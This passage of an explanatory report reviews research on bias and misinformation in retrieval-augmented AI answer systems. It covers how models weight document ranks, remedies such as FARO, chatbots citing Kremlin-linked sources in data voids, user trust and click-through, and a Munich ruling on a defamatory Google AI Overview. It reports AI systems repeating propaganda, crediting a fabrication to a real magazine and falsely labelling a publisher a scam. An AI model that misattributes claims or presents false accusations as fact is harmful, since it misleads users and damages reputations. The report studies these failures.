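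The models weighted document ranks differently. On political questions, Llama and Gemma relied most on the first documents, Mistral on both ends of the list, and Qwen on all ranks fairly evenly. On gender questions, Qwen gave more weight to later documents, so the preference for early passages that Yang and colleagues found is not universal. Each rank mattered less as the number of documents grew.

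In the gender tests with five documents, some ranks had negative weights. Taken literally, a negative weight means that putting a woman's biography at that rank made the model slightly more likely to choose a man. Zhao and colleagues suggest that redundant or conflicting documents interfere with one another. The negative weights could also be due to chance, since an estimate of a weight close to zero can easily have the wrong sign. The formula also assumes that each document's effect is independent of the others, so it cannot represent two documents that matter only in combination.

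### Remedies

Hu and colleagues tried several simple fixes on the conversation task, using a corpus made entirely of unfair items. They measured toxicity with software that estimates the probability, from 0 to 1, that a text is toxic. GPT-4o mini averaged 0.042 without retrieval and 0.062 with the unfair corpus. Instructing the model to be respectful and avoid prejudice lowered the average to 0.034 or 0.049, depending on the wording. Having another model summarise the retrieved text first lowered it to 0.044, apparently because the summaries left out much of the harmful content. Filtering the corpus with commercial moderation tools was less effective, giving 0.051 with one tool and 0.055 with another. Reranking by relevance had almost no effect, as expected, since every candidate was unfair.

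If the bias in answers changes linearly with the bias in the retriever, an operator can offset the generator's bias by biasing the retriever in the opposite direction. Kim and colleagues trained 120 versions of a small embedding model to score documents about women or conservative views above documents about men or liberal views. For the generators with the clearest figures, removing gender bias from the answers took an embedding model with a bias of between +0.32 and +0.38 towards women. A neutral retriever would have left the answers biased towards men. The embedding model had 109 million parameters but could offset the bias of a generator with 405 billion.

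Adjusting the retriever did little harm to search quality. On a general test of whether the top result is relevant, the original retriever scored 0.526, the versions adjusted for gender scored 0.519 to 0.528, and those adjusted for politics scored 0.481 to 0.526. The larger difficulty is choosing the right version. On political questions, the best retriever slant was +0.04 for Llama 3.1 405B and +0.53 for Mistral, so an operator who tuned the retriever for Mistral and later switched to the large Llama model could tilt its answers to the right. Kim and colleagues offer no way to find the best version without testing it on a similar model and similar questions. Their appendix includes a model that responded so little to the documents that no retriever could correct its lean.

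Fair ranking, which reorders the retrieved documents, is simpler than retraining the retriever. Wu and colleagues gave the generator two relevant documents, one about a woman and one about a man. When the man's document came first, the answers favoured men by 0.133. When the woman's came first, the gap was 0.009, and accuracy was about the same (96.4% and 96.8%). The test used documents already known to be relevant, which an operator would not have in practice.

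Much of the research on fair ranking aims instead to give each relevant source a reasonable share of attention. Zhao and colleagues mention work by Kim and Diaz, who wanted generators to refer to their sources in a balanced way, and by Dehghan and McDonald, who examined whether answers are more accurate for questions connected with some groups than with others. An operator may want this kind of fairness for its own sake, but it does not guarantee balanced answers, because the generator's own bias can remain even when each source gets its fair share of attention.

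**Trading relevance against predicted bias.** FARO, the method that Zhao and colleagues built on their formula, scores each candidate document at each rank p:

$$\text{score} = \text{relevance} - \frac{\mu}{|Q|}\,w_p\,a$$

Here a is +1 or −1 depending on the document's group, |Q| is the number of questions, and μ sets how strongly the system favours one group. A document's group counts more at ranks with larger weights, so FARO can put a less relevant document where it best offsets the lean. The software finds the best arrangement for each question at each of 81 values of μ. It then keeps the most relevant overall result whose predicted bias is within 0.1 of zero.

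The table shows the measured results with three documents. Relevance is 1 if the system used the three most relevant of 20 candidates and 0 if it used the three least relevant.

| Model | Political bias, before → after | Relevance | Gender bias, before → after | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.24 → −0.06 | 1.00 | −0.76 → −0.08 | 0.93 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.18 → −0.14 | 1.00 | −0.47 → −0.10 | 0.85 |
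| Mistral 7B | −0.36 → +0.04 | 0.91 | −0.62 → −0.04 | 0.85 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.47 → +0.05 | 0.81 | −0.65 → −0.08 | 0.84 |

Correcting gender bias reduced relevance more in most cases because the collection had fewer biographies of women to choose from. FARO brought the measured bias within 0.1 of zero in 17 of the 24 settings, which may be what the abstract's "17 of 24" refers to. Gemma's political bias stayed outside this limit however many documents it received, and got slightly worse with two documents (from −0.145 to −0.155). A standard optimisation method achieved similar relevance and ran faster on small problems, but found no solution in two of Qwen's political settings.

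FARO needs a group label for every document, which is easy to supply for biographies but harder for most web pages. Its relevance score measures only how similar a document is to the question. The test questions each have two acceptable answers, so they cannot be used to check whether a less relevant document would make an answer wrong.

### What a bias score of zero can hide

Without documents, Mistral refused all 220 gender questions, so its measured bias was zero. With one document, it answered 99% of them and scored −0.78, a strong tilt towards men. Retrieval exposed this tilt, but Zhao and colleagues point out that the earlier zero was not evidence of fairness.

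Refusals can even reverse a conclusion. The next table shows each model's political bias score from the same study divided by the share of questions the model answered, which gives the lean among its answers.

| Model | No document: score | No document: refused | No document: lean among answers | One document: score | One document: refused | One document: lean among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
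| Gemma 2 9B | −0.10 | 89% | −0.91 | −0.17 | 15.5% | −0.20 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.23 | 65.5% | −0.65 | −0.32 | 0% | −0.32 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.72 | 0% | −0.72 | −0.30 | 0% | −0.30 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.80 | 0% | −0.80 | −0.32 | 0% | −0.32 |

Retrieval made Gemma and Mistral more biased by the raw scores, but it made all four models much less biased when only the questions they answered are counted. The second comparison is imperfect because Gemma answered only 22 questions without a document, and those may not have been typical. Still, the difference between the two results is a good reason to report refusals beside every bias score. The results for FARO's rankings do not include refusal rates, so some of the improvement could in principle come from models answering fewer questions.

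BBQ has a similar weakness. Hu and colleagues count refusals as unbiased, and on BBQ the older Llama 2 models looked fairer than GPT-4o partly because they refused more often. An earlier version of *No Free Lunch* (2024) suggested that the Llama models may also have looked fairer because they did little better than random guessing on BBQ, and random guesses do not favour the stereotype. Accuracy on the questions that give enough information to answer helps to distinguish a fair model from one that is guessing.

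An equal split between groups is also the right target only for questions designed to have an equal split. Suppose women teach nine of the pool's twelve swimming classes, and residents ask the council's chatbot who teaches each one. If half its answers named men, at least three would be wrong. Zhao and colleagues accept this limit and apply their target only to questions with two equally plausible answers. On a political question where the evidence strongly favours one side, forcing an even split would make the answers less accurate.

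Even on suitable questions, an average score can miss bias on individual topics. A model that always took the liberal side on guns and the conservative side on wages could score zero overall, although its answers on both subjects would be one-sided. The scores by Kim and colleagues and by Zhao and colleagues also cover only two groups at a time. Correcting for gender might worsen an imbalance in race or age, and neither study tested for that.

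## Which sources and viewpoints do answer systems favour?

In the controlled tests of political slant, researchers chose which documents the model saw. In a deployed answer system, the retriever picks a few pages from a very large number, and the generator then follows some of them more closely than others and cites some of them. Either step can favour a source or a viewpoint.

Suppose a blogger writes that the council has secretly agreed to sell the swimming pool. The claim is false, but a chatbot with web search repeats it. There are three likely explanations:

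- The web has no good page on the subject. The council never heard the rumour, so it never denied it, and the blog is the only source. Researchers call such a gap a *data void*.
- The search ranks a poor page above a good one. The council has published a denial, but it comes fortieth in the results and the blog comes third.
- The generator frames good pages badly. It receives both the blog and the denial, and writes that the sale is "a matter of debate".

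If no source addressed the claim, a new page from the council would fill the gap. If a denial existed but ranked too low to be retrieved, better ranking would get it to the generator. Neither change would help if the generator already had the denial but treated it as one of two opinions.

The links in an answer may not include every page the model read. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5 searched the web in two ways, only one of which produced citations. The testers had to work out its sources from the text of its answers.

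### What makes a document convincing to a model?

How much a page influences a model's answer seems to depend largely on how well it fits the question. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, paired controversial questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, with real web pages that argued for yes or no. A page's relevance to the question strongly affected the models' answers, while features that people find important, such as scientific references and a neutral tone, had little effect.

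Ignoring references and neutral tone is partly justified, since a propagandist can supply both. But relevance is just as easy to fake. For example, a blog post headed "Is the council selling the pool?" matches a resident's question more closely than the minutes of the meeting that settled the matter.

Chang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *What External Knowledge is Preferred by LLMs?*, argue that models also prefer passages that support one another. They used 1,336 questions that each require several facts, and wrote false evidence by swapping the answer for another of the same type, such as "Canada" for "United States". Some versions kept the whole chain of false evidence, while others lacked a key piece or used vaguer terms. On one question set, GPT-4 gave the false answer 86.5% of the time with the whole chain, 52.2% with a piece missing and 59.0% with the vaguer terms. Llama 2 13B was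 nearly as easy to mislead with a piece missing (76.9%) as with the whole chain (78.2%).

Part of GPT-4's gap may not reflect preference, because an incomplete chain gives the model less information from which to derive the false answer. The experiment also used pieces that complete one another, so it does not show that repeating a single claim makes it more persuasive. Both studies used models from 2024 or earlier.

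### Do the publisher's name and the language matter?

Chatbots sometimes accept a false publisher's name, though the name ought to be a better guide than tone. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test NPR ran with NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI credited the claim to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never reported it. Pro-Russian websites and Russian state media had spread a video that imitated the magazine. In an earlier NewsGuard test, chatbots similarly confused established publications with Russian lookalikes, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025).

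Models can also use a source's identity well. When asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT included a warning that the figures seemed to come from Chinese state media. None of these cases isolates the effect of the source's name, because the text differed too. A controlled test would give a model the same article under two publishers' names and compare how often it cited each version.

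The evidence on whether the language of a question matters is mixed. *The AI lens of cognitive warfare* (Samokhodskyi, 2026) describes a test of six Western, Russian and Chinese models on seven questions about Russian propaganda, including one on the false claim that the Bucha massacre was staged. Euronews (2026) reports that the language of the question affected how likely the answers were to contain disinformation or propaganda. But in 2025 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank that studies disinformation and extremism, found little difference between five languages. Russian state-attributed sources appeared in 12 of 60 results each for Spanish and Italian and 9 of 60 each for German and French, a difference that could easily be chance.

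One possible reason for the disagreement is that ISD tested only English and four other western European languages. NPR describes a study in *Nature* in which models gave more positive answers about China's government and leaders in Chinese than in English, and a similar pattern appeared for other countries with little media freedom. If a government controls most of what people publish in a language, asking a question in that language changes the available evidence. The evidence may differ less between languages with many independent publishers.

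All these tests varied the language of the question, so they cannot show whether a generator given equally good English and Spanish pages would favour the English one. In ISD's test, the Spanish and Italian questions brought up Russian sources that were mostly in English, so a system does not always keep to sources in the user's language.

### How much do data voids explain?

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, compared data voids and *grooming* as explanations for why chatbots cite Kremlin-linked websites. In grooming, propagandists flood the web with false claims so that models will absorb and repeat them. The researchers entered each of 13 prompts into ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, four times in Manchester and four in Bern. Of the 416 responses, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited the Pravda network, a group of Kremlin-linked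 sites.

Almost all of those citations came from narrow prompts that matched Pravda stories, for example about biological laboratories in Armenia. The researchers conclude that the chatbots cited Pravda because better sources were scarce. The results are good evidence about where the problem occurs, although only three of the 13 prompts concerned widely debunked claims. They are weaker evidence against deliberate manipulation, because a propagandist who wanted chatbots to cite a site would choose subjects that nobody else covers. Alyukov and colleagues accept that someone can create a data void on purpose.

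ISD's study also points to data voids, but they cannot explain all its results. It tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek with 300 prompts about the war in Ukraine, and nearly one in five answers cited Russian state-attributed sources, according to The Insider's *Study finds chatbots frequently cite Russian propaganda sources*. The rate was highest for questions about Ukraine's military recruitment, at 40% for Grok and over 28% for ChatGPT, as Euronews (2025) reports. Questions about peace talks returned twice as many of these sources as questions about refugees, even though peace talks are widely covered. Russia is a party to the talks, so an answer may have good reason to cite Russian state media for Russia's position, if it identifies the source.

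A chatbot can also fail to find good pages on a subject when they exist. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), an American think tank, argues in *Surveying Foreign Influence in AI Tools* (2026) that established news organisations have left a gap in what models cite and that authoritarian governments are filling it. Broadcasters that block AI companies from reading their sites would add to such a gap, however well they covered the subject. FDD found state-aligned propaganda in 57% of responses about global conflicts, according to AllSides' *Study warns AI chatbots amplify foreign propaganda* (2026). That figure is far above the 5% in the study by Alyukov and colleagues mainly because the two studies measure different things. An answer can cite a state outlet and still reject its claims.

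### What models do inside a data void

GDI deliberately chose test subjects with little or no mainstream coverage, which makes it easier to see how the generator behaves when good pages are missing. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each gave 128 answers on contested or false claims promoted by Kremlin-aligned sites.

| | Claude Sonnet 5 | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that repeated the claim | 70% | 71% |
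| Of those, presented it as true | 28% | 48% |
| Of those, flagged or contradicted it | 60% | 20% |

The models repeated the claims about equally often but framed them very differently. One question was whether Russia had taken control of the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which it had not. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and added that it had found no independent confirmation. Over eight attempts, Mistral's answers ranged from saying it had found no evidence for the claim to simply replying yes.

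Claude read more high-risk Russian sites than Mistral, including some of the main state outlets, which the testers never saw Mistral read. But Claude's answers also gave readers more warning, so judging the two models only by a list of their sources would have been misleading.

GDI also blocked 191 known propaganda sites from Claude's searches. Those sites had appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 matched answers, and the block reduced this to one. Ten answers agreed with the false claim in one condition and 13 in the other, too few to show a difference. Blocking sites is a more direct test than counting citations because it shows whether answers change when the search results do. Other pages may have carried the same claims, in which case blocking known propaganda sites would not make up for a lack of reliable ones.

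### Invented stories from a sanctioned outlet

*GEO for Geopolitics*, a study by Miller, Perry and Devine for the British think tank Demos, examines a single source, the Foundation to Battle Injustice. GEO stands for generative engine optimisation, the business of getting AI systems to retrieve and cite a client's pages. The foundation presents itself as a human rights group, but Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of the Wagner paramilitary force, founded it, and the EU and the United States have sanctioned it. Euronews published findings from the study in July 2026.

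The researchers took 50 claims from ten of the foundation's articles, including one that Ukraine uses the bodies of dead soldiers in meat products. They prompted five models, from xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral, about these claims in English, German and French. *AI Manipulation* (Miller, 2026) puts the total at 3,000 responses. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien) reports that 16.6% of the responses treated the foundation's material as a legitimate part of the debate or endorsed it. Another 30.9% discussed the subject without saying that the source was under sanctions, and 52% rejected or debunked the false claims in some way.

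Missing pages and poor framing probably both contributed. Reputable outlets have little reason to cover a newly invented story, so these claims were likely to fall into data voids. But about half the answers rejected the claims, so a data void did not make repeating them inevitable.

Miller also blames how the foundation's material reaches the search step. The models cited it through 437 links on connected sites, which made one source look like many. Of the pages Demos checked, 98% gave AI software unlimited permission to extract their text. flyingpenguin's *Haversack of RAG*, a critical blog post, accepts that chatbots go along with leading questions about one time in six, but objects to the conclusion that Russia rigged the sites for AI. The objection seems fair with regard to the 98% figure, because ordinary websites may be just as open. Comparing the foundation's rankings with those of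 similar sites would be a better test.

The study is also a limited guide to consumer products. OpenAI replied that the model tested, GPT-4.1 Mini, was available only to developers and has since been retired. Mistral likewise distinguished the raw model from its finished assistant.

### What the search step lets through

Some chatbots give access to pages that ordinary search engines withhold. The press-freedom organisation Reporters Without Borders (RSF) asked six chatbots for news from RT, Sputnik and other Russian outlets under EU sanctions. *AI chatbots serve up content from Russia’s sanctioned state-run outlets, RSF finds* (Poukhli, 2026) reports that three produced full summaries with links and quotations, sometimes after reading pages that said the outlets were under sanctions. *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (The Insider, 2026) names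 the chatbots. Google search did not offer the RT and Sputnik websites as of April, according to *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (DFRLab, 2026). RSF asked for the outlets by name, so its test measures access and cannot show that chatbots prefer them.

The wording of a search also affects which pages a system finds. In *Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories* (2026), Kateryna Kasianenko, Ashwin Nagappa and Caroline Gardam of the Australian research centre ADM+S describe how they studied this using two conspiracy theories. The first is that the trails behind aircraft, which believers call "chemtrails", are part of a programme to modify the weather or climate. The second is that "15-minute cities", which are planned to put services close to people's homes, are a scheme to monitor and control residents.

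For a week in January 2026, the researchers collected the first page of Google results for neutral searches and for searches a believer might type. "15 minute city segregation", for example, produced a notably different overview from "15-minute cities". For both subjects, overviews for the believers' searches generally debunked the theory, though often only by calling it misinformation. But 12.5% of the overviews about 15-minute cities presented false claims as one side of a legitimate debate.

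The ordinary results for the believers' searches also included YouTube videos and Facebook posts that promoted the theories, so the search was partly at fault. Google replied that overviews are meant to match web content to the words of a query, which is consistent with this. The overviews on chemtrails may have been better because the theory is older and Google demoted problematic results about it after criticism in 2015.

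False balance is a framing problem that is hard to measure. According to the overview in the researchers' example, critics focus on control, "blurring the lines between convenience and surveillance". Someone could reasonably worry about surveillance in a city full of sensors without believing in a global plot, so another team might have classified that answer differently.

*Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) summarises three further audits and also emphasises framing. The chatbots got facts right but failed on context and judgement, subtly lending legitimacy to conspiracy theories. These weaknesses appeared under gradual, sympathetic or manipulated questioning, so the audits are better evidence about how models respond to pressure than about which pages a search returns.

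### Are the cited sources worse than ordinary search results?

In the trending-search audit by Xu and colleagues, AI Overviews cited sites that were more credible on average than the ordinary results on the same page. NPR's test in July 2026 also gives chatbots some support. It compared six chatbots with four search engines on 15 false stories spread by Russia, China or Iran, using a neutral and a leading question about each. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time and left them unchallenged less often than the search results did. AI answers and search results cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites at largely similar rates.

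The AI summaries above search results failed to challenge the stories more often than the ordinary links did. Google's summaries still debunked most of the stories, but Bing's did not. NPR counted a results page as a failure only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood, so a summary could fail while a good page appeared just below it. In those cases the search had found a good page, and either the summary did not draw on it or the generator used it badly. Google objected that such queries are rare and that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context and links.

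Questionable sources may still do harm when they appear. Claude cited state-aligned sites more often when it failed to debunk a story than when it succeeded. These sites may have misled the model, or a lack of good coverage may have caused both the citations and the failures.

The more favourable comparison by Xu and colleagues is compatible with the propaganda audits, because trending subjects usually have plenty of news coverage, while the audits focus on subjects with little. In an invented example, cited sites average 0.74 out of 1 for credibility on 98 searches and 0.30 on two searches that fall into data voids. The overall average is still 0.73, which hardly reveals the two bad searches.

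## Do users notice errors, and do the answers change what they believe?

Surveys and browsing records show that many people now see AI answers, most people who rely on these answers trust them, and few open the cited pages. Most of the evidence on how often readers notice errors or come away with false beliefs is indirect.

### How many people see AI answers?

Far more people see AI answers in search results than ask a chatbot for news. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026) is based on a survey in nine countries, including Argentina, Japan, the UK and the US. Simon (2026), who co-wrote the report, gives the main results in *AI is becoming an information gateway*. In the week before the survey, 57% of respondents saw or engaged with an AI-generated answer in a search engine. Some 38% used generative AI to get information, up from 11% in 2024, but only 9% used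 it for news.

Other surveys give different figures for news because they ask different questions. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), part of a larger international survey, puts weekly use of chatbots for news at 10%, up from 7% a year earlier. *News Report 2026* (2026), from the UK communications regulator Ofcom, found that 21% of adults use AI tools for news. *One in five Britons now using AI to access news* (Ponsford, 2026) reports that the share was 37% among those aged 25 to 34. Ofcom asked about the past month, not the past week, and encouraged people to count news they had come across by chance.

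Few people depend on these tools alone for news. In the larger Reuters Institute survey, 1% of respondents called AI their main source of news. In Ofcom's survey, 5% got news only through online intermediaries, which include search engines and social media as well as AI tools. Most people who receive a false answer about the news could therefore still come across the truth elsewhere, unless the claim falls into a data void.

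People can see AI answers without choosing to. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* found that 18% of Google searches in browsing records from March 2025 produced an AI Overview. Overviews appeared for 8% of searches of one or two words and 60% of those that began with a question word. In an experiment in early 2026, about 42% of searches produced an overview, though the participants were not a representative sample. People who see an overview may not read it. In February 2026, 60% of US adults said they ever read such summaries, according to Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans overall say they read AI search summaries*.

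### Do people trust the right answers?

Simon reports that 75% of people who used AI for factual questions said they trusted the answers, as did 72% of those who used it for news. But only 21% cited more reliable information as a reason for using AI, while 64% cited speed and ease.

Part of this trust is self-selection, since people who distrust the tools tend not to use them. In the Reuters Institute's chatbot survey, 44% of users trusted news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users.

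High trust can be reasonable, because many of the answers are right, but users should trust the wrong ones less. Suppose two readers each see 100 answers, 90 right and 10 wrong, and each accepts 75. A survey would record 75% trust for both. But the first reader accepts answers regardless of their accuracy and so believes seven or eight false ones, while the second is good at spotting errors and believes only one.

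The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) found that half of those who encountered AI search answers trusted them, but many said they checked traditional sources on higher-stakes subjects such as health and politics. People's confidence in their own judgement is not good evidence of how well they judge. Ofcom's *Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles* (2026) reports that 72% of adults felt confident about judging accuracy online. When Ofcom tested whether people could spot a fake social media profile, users aged 25 to 34 were the most likely to misjudge it (17%), although they were among the most active online. The test did not involve AI answers, but this age group also uses AI for news most often.

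Trust in an answer may also depend on which publisher it cites. *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* (Reeves, 2026) describes an Ipsos survey of 1,000 people in the UK, run for the AOP, a publishers' trade body. Trust in an answer was above 90% when people completely trusted the cited source, around 25% when they neither trusted nor distrusted it, and around 10% when they completely distrusted it. Reeves concludes that people's view of the publisher determines whether they trust the answer.

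A correlation can't establish that conclusion, since a generally trusting person would rate both the publisher and the answer highly. The AOP also has an interest in showing that its members' names are valuable to AI companies. If Reeves is right, though, false attributions are a serious problem. When Meta AI credited a Russian fabrication to *Le Point*, the magazine's name would have made the story more believable. A respected name is also weak evidence that the cited page supports the claim, because Xu and colleagues found that a source's reputation and its support for the claim were largely unrelated in AI Overviews. A better test of the name's influence would be to show randomly chosen readers the same answer with different publishers' names beside it.

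### How often do people open the cited pages?

People report opening sources far more often than browsing records suggest. The table keeps the two kinds of evidence apart.

| Evidence | Group | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Survey, 2025 | People who saw AI answers in search results | One third say they always or often click through |
| AOP survey | ChatGPT users in the UK | 26% say they would click at least one media link |
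| AOP survey | People shown a Google search with an AI Overview | 34% say they would click at least one media link |
| Browsing records, March 2025 | US visits to Google pages with an AI Overview | 1% led to a click on a cited source |

The AOP figures, from *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026), describe intentions. The surveys also count people, while the browsing records count visits, so someone who opens a source only for important questions could truthfully say they click but do so on a small share of visits.

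In a Reuters Institute survey of 27 markets, 4% of all respondents said they always or often click through from chatbots to news sources, compared with 19% from search engines. Both percentages include people who never use the service for news. Only 9% of respondents used chatbots for news, so a little under half of those users say they always or often click through.

In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) at Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 US adults for a month and recorded what they did after each of 91,121 visits to a Google search page. When the page had an AI overview, people clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits and ended their browsing session after 26%. When it didn't, the figures were 15% and 16%.

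The 1% figure is probably too low. Chapekis and colleagues reran the searches in April to see which produced overviews, and some answers and links would have changed by then. They also counted only the first three cited links, and a phone may show none until the user expands the overview. These problems could plausibly double or triple the figure, but they are unlikely to bring it close to the 34% in the AOP survey.

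Google objected that the method was flawed and the searches unrepresentative, as the trade publication PPC Land reported. One reason for caution is that overviews appear more often for questions, and a person who asks a simple question may need only a short answer. Chapekis and colleagues therefore fitted a statistical model that accounts for the form and length of the query and for each person's habits. In its simplest case, a short query that isn't a question, an overview multiplies the odds of clicking a result by

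$$e^{-0.68} \approx 0.51$$

so the odds are about half as high. The gap narrows for longer queries. Taken at face value, the published coefficients imply that for an eight-word question with a noun and a verb, the odds of a click are only about a quarter lower with an overview, though some of those coefficients are imprecise. The model still cannot rule out every other difference between the searches, and Chapekis and colleagues make no causal claim.

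### An experiment that hid the overviews

In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) tested the effect of AI Overviews in an experiment. In January 2026 they recruited 1,065 people in the US who used Google and the Chrome browser on a desktop computer. Each person installed a browser extension for two weeks, and it randomly assigned them to one of three groups. The first group saw Google as usual. For the second, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the space. For the third, it sent all searches to AI Mode, Google's conversational search interface.

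When a search triggered an overview, people who could see it clicked 0.38 ordinary results on average, compared with 0.61 for people for whom the extension hid it. Overviews reduced these clicks by 38% and made searches 33% more likely to end without any click. Agarwal and Sen revised these estimates to 39.8% and 34.5%. The two groups behaved alike on searches that triggered no overview, which is good evidence that the overviews caused the difference.

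The relative drop is close to the one in the Pew data, where people clicked ordinary results 47% less often on pages with overviews. Clicking was more common in the experiment, perhaps because it counted several clicks after one search, while Chapekis and colleagues recorded only the next action. Both studies suggest that citations attract a small share of clicks. In the experiment, links inside overviews received about 8% of all clicks. In the Pew data, people clicked a cited source on 1% of visits to pages with overviews and an ordinary result on 8%, so cited sources received about a ninth of those clicks.

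After two weeks, the people without overviews were just as satisfied with their searches as those with overviews. They said they found information as easily, and they rated the results as highly. Most had not worked out what the researchers had changed, so they were probably not trying to give a particular answer.

Hiding the overviews should have improved ratings of search quality if people often caught mistakes in them, and lowered the ratings if the overviews helped a great deal. The lack of a difference could mean that people noticed few errors and gained little, or that annoyance and convenience cancelled out. A general question at the end of two weeks may also miss the effect of a handful of bad answers.

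Results for the AI Mode group are harder to interpret because many people dropped out and many used other extensions to get around the change. Those who stayed clicked through to websites much less than the group with ordinary Google, but they may have been the people who liked AI answers most.

### Would opening the source expose the mistake?

Low click rates matter most for unsupported claims, which a reader can detect by comparing the answer with the cited page. In the trending-search audit by Xu and colleagues, 58.1% of overviews contained at least one such claim. If 1,000 people each saw one of the audited overviews, about 581 would see an overview with an unsupported claim. If 1% of them opened a cited page, that would be about six people. An overview usually cites several pages, so those six might not open the one they needed. This is only an illustration, since the two rates come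 from different searches a year apart.

Opening the page doesn't help readers notice an error when the page itself is wrong, like the council's old leaflet. They may also notice an error without opening the page, because they already know the answer or see a contradicting headline among the ordinary results. Agarwal and Sen's experiment suggests that fewer people would click on that headline when an overview sits above it, since overviews reduced clicks mainly in searches where they appeared at the top.

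People who distrust an answer do not necessarily check it. PPC Land reports that, among people who saw AI search answers in the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey, 46% of those who trusted the answers said they clicked through, compared with 20% of those who distrusted them. The publication suggests that people use the links to learn more rather than to verify the answer. Distrustful people may instead ignore the answer and read something else, which would protect them from its errors as well as checking would.

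In the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey, people who click through from chatbots are more likely than users of search engines or social media to say they want to verify the news or learn about its source. Their most common reason, though, was wanting more detail (51%). A third of those who use chatbots for news also ask the chatbot whether a news source is reliable. That may help with an obscure website, but the chatbot's assessment of the source can be wrong for the same reasons as its original answer.

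### Do AI answers narrow what people read?

Chapekis and colleagues mention that other researchers, including Sharma, Liao and Xiao in *Generative Echo Chamber?* (2024), worry that generated answers could bias how people look for information and make them rely on fewer sources. The hiding experiment supports the concern about fewer sources, because people with overviews made as many searches as those without but opened fewer websites, so they read fewer sources in full. The researchers did not report whether people's searches became more one-sided.

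Even if readers click on fewer links, an overview that draws fairly on five pages could expose them to more viewpoints than the single page they would otherwise have opened. The Pew Research Center data also provides little evidence that overviews concentrate attention on the largest sites. Wikipedia, YouTube and Reddit together made up 15% of the sources listed in overviews and 17% of those in standard results. Government sites were more common in overviews (6% compared with 2%). These figures are shares of links, though, and the generator may use some of the linked pages much more than others.

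### What people gain

The main benefit people report is convenience. In the Reuters Institute's survey of chatbot use, 42% of those who used chatbots for news wanted more depth or explanation, and 39% said chatbots were faster than other ways of getting news. The most common use, also at 42%, was asking follow-up questions, which readers can't do with a printed article or a list of links.

Agarwal and Sen found no comparable gain for AI Overviews, but the results don't conflict. People who choose a chatbot presumably find it useful, while the experiment measured the effect of overviews on everyone in the sample, including people who had never wanted an AI answer. It also compared overviews with ordinary Google results, which already answer many routine questions quickly. A resident who reads the correct Sunday opening time in an overview still saves a click, but that benefit may be too small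 to affect a satisfaction score two weeks later.

Satisfaction is also a poor measure of accuracy. A person who gets a wrong answer quickly and never finds out will report a good search. To test whether AI answers help people, a study would have to record how many questions they got right, and how quickly, with and without the AI answer.

### How to test for changed beliefs

The hiding experiment could be adapted to measure beliefs. Its browser extension recorded when a search would have produced an overview, even for people who never saw it. Fact-checkers could identify the overviews that contained false claims, and researchers could then quiz both groups on those subjects. If false beliefs were more common among people who had seen the overviews, that would show the overviews' effect compared with ordinary search results. Repeating the quiz a month later would show whether the beliefs lasted.

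Agarwal and Sen did not measure beliefs, and the surveys could not separate the effect of an answer from what people already thought. Asking people later whether an AI answer misled them would not work either, because those who still believe a false claim will say no.

Even a good experiment of this kind would cover only some users. Agarwal and Sen's participants were active desktop users of one browser, and the effect on clicks appeared to be stronger among older people and those comfortable with AI tools. The effect on a whole population could also differ from the sum of the effects on individuals. Someone who reads a false answer may repeat it to a friend whose overviews are hidden, which would shrink the measured difference between the two groups. Corrections can spread the same way. Switching overviews on in some regions and off in others would capture more of this spread than assigning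 individuals, but only the company that runs the search engine could easily do it.

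## What harm has been documented, and who has been held responsible?

In 2026 a court in Munich held Google responsible for false statements in its AI Overviews, and Google said it would appeal. Elsewhere, named people and businesses say in lawsuits that they lost work or had their reputation damaged because of a false AI answer. For many other errors the harm is only projected, because audits measure how often the answers are wrong but don't identify anyone who was harmed.

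### A publisher mistaken for a scam

On 28 May 2026, LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, ruled on a complaint by a publishing house and its subsidiary. Google's search box had suggested adding the German word for "scam" when someone typed the publisher's name. On 20 January, a search for this combination produced an AI Overview that began with "Yes" and described the company as known for dubious business practices. It listed features of the supposed scam, such as luring customers into subscriptions they had not knowingly agreed to, and gave readers advice. A second search six days later produced similar accusations.

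The system did retrieve documents, but the first source it listed was a law firm's warning about a different business, which didn't mention the publishers. The overview itself had connected the companies, so the claim was both false and unsupported. A reader who opened that source could have noticed the problem.

The publishers complained by email on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form, which they then used. A search on 10 February still returned much the same text, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. Later overviews included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious business.

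### Whose statement is an AI Overview?

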